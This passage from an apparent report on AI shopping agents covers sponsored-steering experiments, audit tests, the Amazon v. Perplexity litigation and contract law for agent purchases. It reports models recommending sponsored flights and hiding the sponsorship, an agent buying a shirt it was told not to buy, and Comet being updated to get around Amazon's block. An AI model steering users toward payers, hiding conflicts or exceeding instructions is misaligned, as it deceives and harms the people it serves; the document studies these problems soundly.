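Newer models have replaced most of those tested in these three experiments, so the results are a better guide to what to test for than to how a current agent will shop.

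### Biased or disloyal?

None of these shopping experiments shows disloyalty. An agent that favours the top row helps whichever seller is there, and it may do so without anyone intending it. Bansal and colleagues attribute customers' losses in their market to agents' mistakes, not to conflicting incentives. But someone can profit from a bias by selling whatever triggers it. For example, a shopping website can auction its top row without giving the agent any instructions. The "Sponsored" tag slightly reduced sales in Allouah and colleagues' shop, but sellers who pay for that tag usually get a better position as well.

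Testing for disloyalty requires a conflict of interest. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, created one for 23 models by having them act as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt encouraged the models to favour sponsoring airlines but didn't require it. Each model could recommend a sponsored flight or one that cost roughly half as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers chose the sponsors at random for each trial, so a preference for particular airlines can't explain the results.

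The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64.1% on average) than to users who seemed poor (48.6%). In a second experiment, users asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights. But when models brought up a sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, an omission that is harder for a user to catch than an outright lie.

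Instructions to put the customer first didn't always help. When Wu and colleagues told models to serve only the customer, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time. These experiments show what can happen when a provider asks a model to favour sponsors, but not how many providers do so. A provider that does is itself being disloyal to the customer.

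### Tests a user or auditor can run

An auditor can reveal a position bias by shuffling the listings in a test shop, and a user can do so by giving the agent the same five kettles in a different order. Each product should appear in each position equally often. Buecheler and colleagues warn that an agent that always takes the first of two options will choose each product half the time if the order alternates, and so will appear to have no preference. The auditor has to record the position of each choice as well as the product.

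Repeating a request helps to distinguish a preference from chance. If two offers are equally good and the agent picks between them at random, the probability that it picks the same seller eight times in a row is 2 × (1/2)<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.8%. Eight out of eight is therefore good evidence that something is biasing the choice, but it doesn't show what. Each attempt should start in a new session, so that the agent isn't influenced by its memory of earlier attempts, and should stop before payment.

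An auditor can test whether payment causes an agent to favor a seller by switching which seller pays the provider and checking whether the agent then favors the new payer. Wu and colleagues did this by choosing sponsors at random. This is the most direct test of disloyalty, but an ordinary user can't run it because it requires control over the provider's instructions.

Users can instead give the agent an errand whose best answer they already know. Suppose someone has found the cheapest price, delivery included, for each of five household items and asks the agent to do the same. The agent's choices cost $6 too much for one item, $9 too much for another and nothing extra for the other three, an average of $3 per item. These could be honest mistakes. In one of Allouah and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the price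 difference was small. If both overpriced offers came from sellers that pay the provider a commission, the user has more reason to be suspicious, although five items are too few to prove anything.

To make that comparison, the user needs to know how the provider makes money. Its terms of service or help pages may mention commissions, affiliate links, advertising or "partners". A provider that charges for a subscription may also earn commissions, and a shop that offers its own agent has an obvious reason to keep the sale. The user can learn from this which sellers to watch, though none of it proves steering.

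Asking for a comparison can reduce steering as well as reveal it. Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated Wu and colleagues' flight experiment in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), using ten openly available models and two from OpenAI. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI models. However, the models had only two flights to compare. On a real errand, the agent also chooses which offers to put in the table, so it could leave out the $425 flight.

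Asking the agent why it chose a product is less useful. Cheong and colleagues cite research in which the position of an answer influenced a model's choice, but the model's explanation gave other reasons.

### Making loyalty more likely

The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues for holding AI agents to a fiduciary standard. It answers the objection that models are too opaque for companies to guarantee loyalty by saying that this would be a reason not to release them. Such a duty would have to bind the provider. Cheong and colleagues point to existing laws that regulate firms as well as individuals, including California's Talent Agencies Act, which prohibits talent agencies from sharing fees with employers. A similar ban for shopping agents would be attractive because an investigator could look for a prohibited payment without proving that it changed a recommendation.

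Cheong and colleagues also warn that undivided loyalty could be dangerous, because an agent that ignored its provider's safety rules might help a user harm others. This risk is a good reason for exceptions on safety and legality, but it doesn't justify secret commissions. A bigger problem with a general duty of loyalty is proving that an agent breached it. A user who overpaid by $25 can't see the system prompt, and a single bad choice looks the same whether a commission or a mistake caused it.

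Disclosing payments is a milder remedy, but labels may not protect people well. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose e-books. When a chatbot promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% of participants chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used ordinary search. Adding a "Sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. It is less clear that the participants were worse off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) notes that the same research found no significant decline in people's willingness to keep their book rather than take $1.

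A user who delegates the whole purchase may not see the "sponsored" label on a listing. The software can read it, and the models in Allouah and colleagues' shop chose sponsored products slightly less often. But the label discloses only the seller's payment to the shop. To judge the agent, the user needs to know how much the seller paid the agent's provider. Ideally, the receipt would show that amount beside the price of the best alternative.

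Competition could help if users can tell which agents serve them well. Someone who paid $450 without learning about the $425 offer has no reason to switch. Allouah and colleagues therefore propose public profiles showing how each agent responds to position, price, ratings and tags. Testers would have to revise the profiles after each release, since an update can reverse a bias. The CMA wants people to be able to take their data and preferences to another agent. *AI and Consumer Markets*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that UK competition law may apply when a dominant platform favours its own services or restricts rival agents.

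For an expensive purchase, a user can create some competition by asking another provider's agent for a quote. This works best if the second agent uses a different model and a different source of listings, because otherwise both may miss the same offer.

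## Getting a website to accept the agent

An agent can compare offers only from shops that allow it access. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Customers who had sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a pop-up that said, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use." Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had declined, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

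Those customers had Amazon accounts, could have bought the same things themselves, and had told the software to shop for them. But a customer's permission covers only what the agent may do for the customer, and the shop may want some control over whom it deals with. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading American case on whether an agent also needs the shop's permission.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

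Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Suppose a user asks the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon. The browser loads an Amazon page, and the Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The servers work out the next step, such as typing "kettle" in the search box, and send an instruction back. The browser carries it out, Amazon returns a new page, and the cycle repeats. Perplexity's servers communicate only with the user's computer, and only the browser communicates with Amazon, as the law firm WSGR explains in its account of the case.

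Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorized to use the store. According to Amazon's complaint, which PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* summarizes, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it. In a letter to Perplexity on October 31, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet was evading identification and making shopping worse, for example by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery.

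Amazon sued Perplexity in November. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes Amazon's argument that trespass by "code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful, and Perplexity's reply that large companies are bullies when they use legal threats to block innovation.

Amazon's suit against Perplexity relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and on a similar California law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that, under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or beyond what was authorized, obtained information, and thereby caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

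On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring Comet's agent from Amazon while the case continued. She thought the question was close, but found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorized Perplexity, even if its customers had. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the appeals court paused the order before it took effect.

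### Who enters the shop?

Chesney had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. Power Ventures ran a website that let people manage several social networks in one place. Its users gave it access to their Facebook accounts, and it caused messages to go out on Facebook. The court held it liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop. The judges compared Power Ventures to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then visits the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank can refuse to let that person back in, even though the friend gave permission.

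Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) states that a platform can revoke an outsider's access even if the user consents, which is the principle Chesney took from the case. On that view, Amazon's letter ended any permission Perplexity had through its customers.

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on August 4, 2026, because Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers. The court did not decide whether Perplexity needed Amazon's permission. It reasoned that access under the CFAA means entering a computer system, and that the law applies to "whoever" does so, which means a person. It considered the Assistant a tool, however advanced. Since Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's, the person who entered was the user, with the Assistant's help. The California claim failed for the same reason.

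The court didn't overrule *Power Ventures*. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the earlier decision focused on authorization and assumed, with little analysis, that Power Ventures itself had accessed Facebook. Power Ventures' systems had also acted on Facebook directly, whereas Comet's requests come from the user's machine.

The judges were also wary of the consequences of Amazon's reading of the CFAA, which is a criminal law as well as a basis for private suits. Courts resolve doubts about criminal laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access was a crime, a customer who asked it to buy a kettle might be guilty of helping to commit it.

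The distinction is easy to apply, but it has little to do with what shoppers or shops care about. Many agents, like the one that bought the kettle at the start, run on the provider's computers and contact shops from there. The customer gives the same instruction and the shop receives the same order as with an agent in the customer's browser, but Cooley and Ropes & Gray both expect the provider to face a greater risk under the CFAA when the agent runs on its own computers. That gives providers a legal reason to put the agent in the customer's browser, which isn't obviously safer, because the customer may also be logged in to a bank and an email account there.

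### What Amazon can still do

The August opinion was a forecast of who would win, based on the evidence so far. FindLaw reports that Amazon petitioned on August 18 for a rehearing by the full Ninth Circuit. On September 10 the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep Comet out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). But the anti-hacking claims continue in the lower court, according to the legal technology company HaystackID. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the Ninth Circuit never decided whether Perplexity lacked authorization or whether Amazon had shown the $5,000 loss. A company that controlled its agent more closely than Perplexity did might itself count as accessing the site.

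Amazon can also turn to contract law. The court said in a footnote that its decision does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. In an earlier dispute, the data company hiQ, which collected public profiles from LinkedIn, persuaded the Ninth Circuit that this probably didn't violate the CFAA. But the lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction. WSGR lists other claims that the Perplexity ruling leaves open, including interference with Amazon's property and bypassing technical protections in violation of copyright law.

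Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. Constantin reports that Amazon relies on contract law in it and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the accusation is about how Comet's messages are routed, and Amazon can prove it, the appeal was based on a factual error.

The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to serve Comet. It removed an order that barred Perplexity, but Amazon may still try to detect the agent and block it, as it did with Muse a few weeks later. A user in the western United States can therefore be fairly confident that running an agent like Comet in their own browser doesn't count as hacking by its provider, but they can't count on the shop to let the agent finish the task.

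### The user's tool and the user's act

Perplexity won because the court treated its agent's visit to Amazon as the customer's own. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, whether Amazon can bring a claim against the customer if the customer is the one who enters the site.

A hacking claim against the customer looks weak. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorized access when they reach parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they look at permitted information for an improper purpose. Customers are allowed to see their own basket and order history. A contract claim is easier to imagine, because the customer has an agreement with Amazon and the pop-up tells them that the agent is breaking it. Still, a shop is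 unlikely to sue over a small purchase. Closing the account would be cheaper, and a long-standing customer could lose their order history and subscriptions.

Even so, users are probably better off than if Amazon had won. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed the ruling partly because Amazon's reading of the law could have exposed users to criminal liability.

The court limited its reasoning to the word "access" and declined to say whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions under other laws. A judge deciding who pays for forty unwanted kettles is therefore free to consider who built the software and how it failed. But the provider could borrow the court's reasoning and argue that if the agent is merely the customer's tool when it accesses the website, it is still only that when it places the order.

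### The case for a right to delegate

Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. On this view, a customer who may search for a kettle, compare prices and pay may have software do the same. There is some precedent for this, since people choose their own browsers, and blind users have software read pages aloud, without asking each website first. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) in support of Perplexity.

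Giving every site a veto would also limit competition between agents. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and excluding rivals could leave its customers with no alternative. Someone who wanted a second opinion on a $450 purchase would have to shop by hand. The Ninth Circuit gave this concern some weight when it considered the wider effects of the injunction. Judge Milan Smith, quoted by MediaPost, wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

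Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* describes a brief in which the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned that Amazon's reading of the hacking laws would deter journalists and researchers who automate their browsing in the public interest. Goldman argues that if contract terms could bar any kind of visit, ordinary users would have to check whether they had permission before using each site, and could incur serious liability by accident.

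The difficulty with a right to automate anything one may do by hand is that software can do it on a much larger scale. Goldman recalls *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won. As he understands the murky facts, it concerned software that ticket brokers used to buy up scarce seats. Each broker could have bought tickets by hand, so the right would seem to protect them too. But a person can click only so fast, and that limit gave other fans a chance. A workable right to delegate would have to preserve such limits, perhaps by capping purchases per customer whether a person or software makes them.

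Goldman also sees why the law might respect a clear refusal like Amazon's, since operators need to be able to keep out hostile traffic. However, he expects them to claim more power than they need.

### The platforms' case

Amazon's security argument concerns what the agent's provider can see. Its letter said that Perplexity's terms allowed it to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. Amazon says Muse also appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta replies that these go into secure storage and that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". The Ninth Circuit was unconvinced by the cybersecurity evidence against Comet. Still, an agent that mistakes text on a web page for its principal's instructions is more dangerous inside an account with a saved card, and the shop has to handle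 the resulting fraud reports and returns.

Agents can also reduce a shop's advertising income by bypassing sponsored listings. Amazon earned roughly $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. This explains why Amazon would want to refuse agents, but it is a weaker reason for the law to help. An agent that skips a sponsored kettle and buys an equally good one for $10 less has served its principal. If enough customers used such agents, though, shops might recover the lost advertising income through higher prices or a charge for agents.

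Amazon argued that Comet burdened its systems because it had to build new tools to filter out Comet's traffic. That burden comes mostly from keeping the agent out, so it can't show how much of a burden letting the agent in would be. A small shop could have a better argument, since software may load hundreds of pages to buy one item.

Amazon has also invested in shopping pages that agents skip. It objects that agents ignore the personalization on those pages and show people products that don't reflect their shopping history. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) quotes Scot Wingo, whose company advises retailers on AI agents, as saying that Amazon "doesn't want to just be the back end of the internet". In court, Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, and that this harm justified an injunction. The judges found this argument weak and abstract. The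 experiments with shopping agents suggest that such mistakes do happen, but they mostly hurt the customer, who can always go back to shopping by hand.

Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison suits a company that lists a shop's products in its own marketplace and sells them to its own customers. It suits Comet less well, because the buyer is already Amazon's customer and is using an Amazon account.

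### Should an agent identify itself?

With each request, a browser sends a short text called a *user-agent string*, which normally names the browser and its version. Ropes & Gray explains that Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant. Amazon maintains that an agent should identify itself and leave if the shop refuses it, so an agent that conceals what it is has no right to be there. If an agent inherits its user's permissions, as Perplexity maintains, it doesn't need to identify itself separately.

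Amazon knows from the login whose account is in use, while Riedl and Desai's restaurant might not know whom a booking agent represents. But Amazon can't see whether a person or software is operating the account. Knowing this could help it distinguish an agent from a thief, or warn a provider whose software has started ordering excessive quantities.

An agent that identifies itself is easier to exclude. In November 2025, Modern Retail reported that Amazon had added a rule against "ChatGPT-User", the software ChatGPT uses to fetch live information. Such a rule affects software that gives its real name, but a thief's software can claim to be an ordinary browser. A shop that turns away every declared agent therefore mainly gives honest providers a reason to stop declaring theirs. Identification could also hurt customers, because a shop that recognized a particular model could rearrange the page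 to exploit that model's tendency to choose products in the top row.

It would be fairer to require agents to identify themselves and, in return, to stop sites from refusing them for ignoring advertisements, while still allowing refusal for fraud, excessive load or bulk buying. The Ninth Circuit's ruling requires neither identification nor a limit on refusals. A user-agent string would also be a poor way to identify agents, since any program can copy one. The signed proof of identity that payment companies are developing for checkout is harder to fake.

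Until the rules are clearer, a user can check whether a shop allows agents before sending one, and avoid experimenting with an account they depend on. A user may not know that a shop objects until a pop-up like Amazon's appears, but someone who closes the message and sends the agent back in can't say they didn't know.

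## Accepting terms that no person has read

When a shop lets an agent use its site, the agent usually has to tick a box marked "I agree to the terms and conditions" before it can pay. Those terms can determine whether the customer gets a refund and whether a dispute can go to court. If the agent ticks the box, the customer may have accepted them without knowing they exist.

### How a click makes a contract

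An online contract ordinarily requires reasonable notice and assent. The shop must make clear that there are terms and where to find them, and the customer must do something that shows agreement. Ticking a box next to a visible link usually satisfies both requirements. A site that treats browsing as acceptance and puts the link in small grey type at the foot of the page is less likely to satisfy them. The law firm Proskauer cites hidden terms of this kind as a common reason online terms prove unenforceable.

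Every US state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Its official comments describe a website visitor who must click "agree" to limits on how she uses the site's information before she can download it. The click binds her even if she doesn't read the limits, because she could have seen them first and was free to refuse.

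Notice is harder to judge when the visitor is software. An agent that reads a page's underlying code can find a grey link as easily as a large heading, so a shop could argue that the customer's agent had found terms a person would have missed. But Busch (2026) points out in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* that agents connected directly to a shop's systems never encounter its buttons or prominent notices. For them, any notice would have to be in the data the shop sends.

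### The setup or the click?

When a customer delegates a purchase to a software agent, the customer gives an instruction and the agent later ticks the box to accept the shop's terms. The instruction is a weak form of assent because the customer gave it before anyone had chosen a shop or seen its terms. The agent's click is also weak because the law doesn't regard software as having intentions of its own.

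UETA defines an *electronic agent* as a program used independently to start an action or respond to one, without review by an individual. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the resulting terms. According to the comments, the necessary intention comes from "the programing and use of the machine", so a person supplies the intention by setting up the agent, and the agent's click is the act of acceptance.

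This made sense for the systems its drafters described, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts within limits the carmaker has set. But someone who asks an AI agent for a kettle has programmed nothing, and Proskauer notes that the developer may have programmed it to favour a particular seller, so the programmer's intention may differ from the user's. The drafters partly foresaw this problem. They wrote in 1999 that software might come to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt the definition. Unless courts do so, UETA's wording favours the shop.

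The federal E-SIGN Act, which covers interstate commerce, is less definite. Under the Act, using an electronic agent doesn't in itself invalidate a contract, provided that what the agent did is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but the Act doesn't specify when an action is attributable. Proskauer concludes that this must be settled by the terms governing the transaction or by ordinary contract law. A customer who asked for one kettle could argue that an order for forty was not attributable to them. However, a state that has adopted UETA can generally apply it in place of E-SIGN, so the federal wording matters most in New York, whose own electronic signature law doesn't mention electronic agents.

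### Which mistakes can the customer undo?

Section 10 of UETA lets an individual get out of some orders made by mistake "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 10*, the version in force in that state, uses the same phrase. The right applies only if the shop's system gave the customer no chance to prevent or correct the error. The customer must also tell the shop promptly after discovering the error, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms of sale.

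The table applies that wording to a customer who wants four kettles and is charged for forty:

| What went wrong | Can the customer use this escape? |
|---|---|
| The customer typed 40 on the shop's order page. | Yes, if the shop gave no chance to correct it and the customer meets the other conditions. |
| The customer typed 40 when instructing their own agent. | Probably not, because the error was made in dealing with their own software. |
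| The customer typed 4, but their agent ordered 40. | No, because the individual made no error. |
| The customer ordered 4, but the shop's software recorded 40. | No, for the same reason, although other law may help. |

A customer whose agent ordered forty could try to cancel the order under section 10 of UETA, arguing that the agent's error is the customer's own because the Act treats an electronic agent's acts as those of the person using it. The National Conference's comments reject this argument. They limit the right to cancel to human errors and call an electronic agent's mistake a "system error". Courts don't have to follow the comments, but the text of section 10 also distinguishes between the individual and the electronic agent.

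Even if a court accepted the argument, it might not help the customer, because many shops show a confirmation page before taking an order. According to the comments, which encourage such pages, the escape doesn't apply where the customer had one. The comments were written on the assumption that a person would look at the page. An agent can click through it in a fraction of a second, and the shop can still say that it offered a chance to correct the order.

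Customers whose agents run on the provider's computers might also argue that, when they type 40 by mistake, they are dealing with the electronic agent of "another person", the provider. But section 10 covers errors in messages between the parties to a transaction, and the provider isn't a party to the kettle sale. The argument might help in a dispute with the provider, but it would do little to cancel the order with the shop.

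For system errors, section 10 offers a different remedy if the customer and the shop have agreed on a security procedure. Suppose they agree that the shop will ask for a code before accepting any order of more than ten items. If the shop skips that check and ships forty kettles, the customer can cancel, even if software caused the error. But few customers have such an agreement, and a preview from the customer's own agent doesn't count as one unless the shop has agreed to rely on it.

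All other errors fall under general law, including the law of mistake. One side's mistake usually does not undo a contract, but it may if the other side had reason to know about it. An order for forty kettles to be delivered to a one-bedroom flat might give the shop reason to know, whereas an order for one kettle of the wrong kind would not. The shop could argue that anyone who lets software place orders takes the risk that it will get them wrong.

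### The European model rules

The European Law Institute is a non-profit body that drafts proposals for European law. Its *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (2022) attribute an automated decision to whoever operates the system, and the operator may not deny that the decision is theirs. In April 2025 the Institute adopted more forgiving rules for consumers. *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) describes 25 articles on AI-driven applications used in consumer transactions. The articles are a proposal to lawmakers and have no legal force of their own.

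The Institute's summary, *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), explains that the rules distinguish the consumer's contract with the supplier of the assistant from the consumer's contract with the shop. The consumer typically accepts the first personally, perhaps months before the assistant accepts the second.

Article 22 limits how far an assistant's actions can be attributed to the consumer when the assistant deviates from reasonable expectations. Someone who asked for one kettle would therefore have a strong case against paying for forty. This test suits AI agents better than UETA's test, which depends on who made the error. A user may be unable to tell whether a bad purchase began with an ambiguous instruction or a fault in the software.

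But the shop may have done nothing wrong. It can't see the customer's instructions, and an order that would astonish the customer may look normal to the shop. At the Institute's webinar, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University raised this concern about fairness to traders. The model rules also cover suppliers' liability to third parties, which could allow a shop to recover its loss from the assistant's supplier. The supplier is better placed than the shop or the customer to fix the software. Tang, however, thought some of the liability provisions might burden suppliers too heavily and discourage innovation.

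The rules also try to prevent disputes through design. Under Article 6, suppliers must build the assistant to wait for the consumer's confirmation before it buys, or to go ahead unless the consumer objects, or they must let consumers opt out entirely. The objection option gives little protection to someone who can't respond in time, for example because they are in a meeting. Article 12 deals with conflicts of interest, and Article 15 requires suppliers to warn users if they become aware of problematic trading partners.

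At an earlier stage of the drafting, *Algorithmic Contracts and Consumer Law* (Twigg-Flesner, 2023) also included letting consumers set the assistant's parameters and suspend or disconnect it. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, cautioned at the webinar that some of the final provisions may be too rigid. That worry is fair for a $10 order of light bulbs, where a compulsory confirmation could take more of the user's time than it is worth.

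Current EU consumer law was written for people who place orders themselves. According to Busch, who helped draft the model rules, the Consumer Rights Directive requires consumers to explicitly acknowledge their obligation to pay, typically by pressing a button. It is unclear whether an agent can do this for them or whether a person must confirm separately. Busch also finds little guidance in EU consumer law on who bears the risk when an agent does something unexpected. He raises the idea of giving agents a direct connection for withdrawing from a contract, to match the withdrawal button that websites must offer people.

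### A cheap fare and an arbitration clause

Suppose a traveller tells an agent, "Buy me a ticket home on Friday for under $450." The agent finds a $390 ticket on an airline's website. The page marks the fare as non-refundable and has a box for accepting the airline's terms, which require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The agent ticks the box and pays. On Thursday the traveller's plans change, and the airline refuses to refund the ticket.

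Under UETA, the fare almost certainly binds the traveller, because the two companies' programs could form the contract without a person reviewing it and the agent did what it was told. The European model rules would probably lead to the same result, because cheap tickets are often non-refundable and buying one would not be unexpected.

UETA and Article 22 lead to different results if the traveller had said "refundable tickets only". Under UETA, the agent's purchase is then a system error, so the traveller can't use section 10 to avoid the contract. The law of mistake is unlikely to help either, because the airline had no reason to suspect an error. The traveller might argue that the agent had no actual authority to buy the ticket, but the airline would answer that the order looked authorized. Under Article 22, ignoring an explicit instruction is strong evidence that the assistant deviated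 from reasonable expectations. The traveller would probably not be bound, and the airline would bear the loss even though it had clearly labelled the fare.

The arbitration clause raises a different problem, because the traveller never thought about it. Section 14 of UETA defeats only the objection that no person reviewed the clause. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* also provides that other law determines the terms of the contract. The traveller can still argue, as could a person who had clicked the box, that the airline gave poor notice of the clause or that the clause is too one-sided for a court to enforce.

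An agent might also accept a clause it didn't need to. Permission to buy a ticket implies permission to agree to the terms the airline requires for the sale, but it doesn't obviously imply permission to join the airline's loyalty scheme, which has its own arbitration clause, to save $5. The traveller would have a better argument against the scheme's clause than against the ticket terms, although the airline would see only that someone using the traveller's details had signed up.

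In Europe, Article 22 would probably not remove the arbitration clause from the contract, because people expect a booking assistant to tick standard boxes. The traveller would have to rely on the law of unfair terms. Pichonnaz and Wiewiórowska-Domagalska (2025), in *Increasing Competitiveness through a Revised Information Model*, explain that the EU's highest court requires terms to be clear enough for a consumer to evaluate their economic consequences. The court applies this test to an average consumer, so it doesn't matter whether this traveller or the agent read the clause. The EU directive on unfair terms also lists some compulsory arbitration clauses among the terms that may be unfair. The European traveller may therefore have the better chance of reaching a court, because of consumer law that predates AI agents.

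If the claim against the airline fails, the traveller can turn to the agent's provider, but it has its own terms, which the traveller probably didn't read either. Proskauer reports that providers of early AI agent devices generally disclaimed responsibility in their terms for what the products did. They also asked users to cover claims arising from use of the products.

### Consent to data use

Cookie banners ask for permission to store small files that can track a visitor. The law treats this consent differently from acceptance of a shop's terms, though an agent may handle both as boxes to tick. Contract law often protects a shop that relies on what the customer appeared to accept, while the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is concerned with what the person actually wants. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and a company that relies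 on it must be able to prove it. The regulation has no equivalent of section 14 of UETA, which recognizes agreements that no individual reviewed.

Consent given through an agent may not be specific, because users tend to give agents broad goals. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which describes agents as pursuing goals rather than isolated tasks. A user who says "accept whatever cookies you need to" has not chosen any particular use of their data. They also can't be informed about companies whose sites the agent hasn't yet visited.

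A narrower instruction could work. Suppose a user tells the agent, "My grocer may use my past orders to suggest recipes." This identifies the company, the data and the purpose, so an agent that later ticks a box for exactly that use is passing on a decision the user has already made. If the box also lets the grocer share the orders with advertisers, the instruction doesn't cover it, and the agent would have to leave the box unticked or ask the user.

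It is much easier to refuse in advance than to consent, because a refusal doesn't have to be specific or informed. An instruction to "reject all optional tracking" works even on websites the user has never heard of. California already requires many businesses to honour a browser signal that opts the user out of the sale of their data. Without an instruction to refuse, an agent may press "Accept all" just to clear the banner from the page.

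Websites also have a reason to care who clicked, because the GDPR puts the burden of proving consent on them. If an agent has identified itself, the site knows that the user may never have seen the banner, and it would be unwise to treat the click as proof of the user's wishes. When the agent runs on the provider's computers, the cookie is stored there and not on the user's laptop, but a shop can still connect the visit to the user if the agent logged in to the user's account.

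### People didn't read the terms before

One reply is that little is lost when software accepts terms for people, because they were already agreeing to terms they hadn't read. Contract law generally treats someone who ticks the box without opening the link the same as someone who studies every clause. Pichonnaz and Wiewiórowska-Domagalska cite a 2021 report by Germany's expert council on consumer issues, which found that giving consumers information has little effect, at least online. The information often reaches them at the wrong moment or in the wrong form.

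Delegation could even leave people better informed about the terms they accept. Busch notes that long disclosures don't overwhelm software as they do people, and that an agent can pick out what matters to a particular consumer. An agent could tell the traveller about an arbitration clause the traveller would never have found alone.

The reply is convincing about the small print but not about the rest of the page. A person who clicks knows that they are making a contract, and with whom. They usually see the total price, and perhaps the word "non-refundable". Someone who delegates the purchase may see none of this. Effort also limits how many contracts people make. A shopper who has to open an account at five shops to compare prices will probably give up after two, but an agent could accept all five sets of terms in a few minutes.

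Any improvement also depends on the agent reporting or acting on what it reads. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that an organization's systems compare the organization's terms with the agent's mandate at the moment of decision. If the agent asks for something the customer never authorized, the system refuses or refers the question to the customer. If the traveller's instruction was to buy only refundable tickets, this check would stop the $390 purchase. It would catch the arbitration clause only if the traveller had thought to mention arbitration. The airline would also have to run the check, even though it could lose a sale by doing so.

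Users can put a simpler version of the check into their own instructions. They can tell the agent to accept only the terms it needs to complete the purchase, and to ask before agreeing to a membership, automatic renewal or optional use of data. They can also ask it to report the refund and dispute terms before it pays, and to save a copy of everything it accepts. If a site prevents the agent from saving or printing the terms, users can have the agent record that too, because under section 8 of UETA, a business that prevents a customer from storing or printing an electronic record can't enforce that record against them.

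## Authorizing a payment the user does not see

Once an agent has accepted a shop's terms, it can usually go on to pay, even if the user never wanted it to. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway. When the user disputes the charge, the retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a charge. Each record may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task the user set.

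### How an old permission lets the purchase through

The agent may have reached the account with an *access token*. Many websites use a standard called OAuth, which lets a user connect an app to an account without giving the app their password. When the user approves the connection, the app receives a token. The app sends this token with each later request, and the website checks that it is valid and covers that kind of request.

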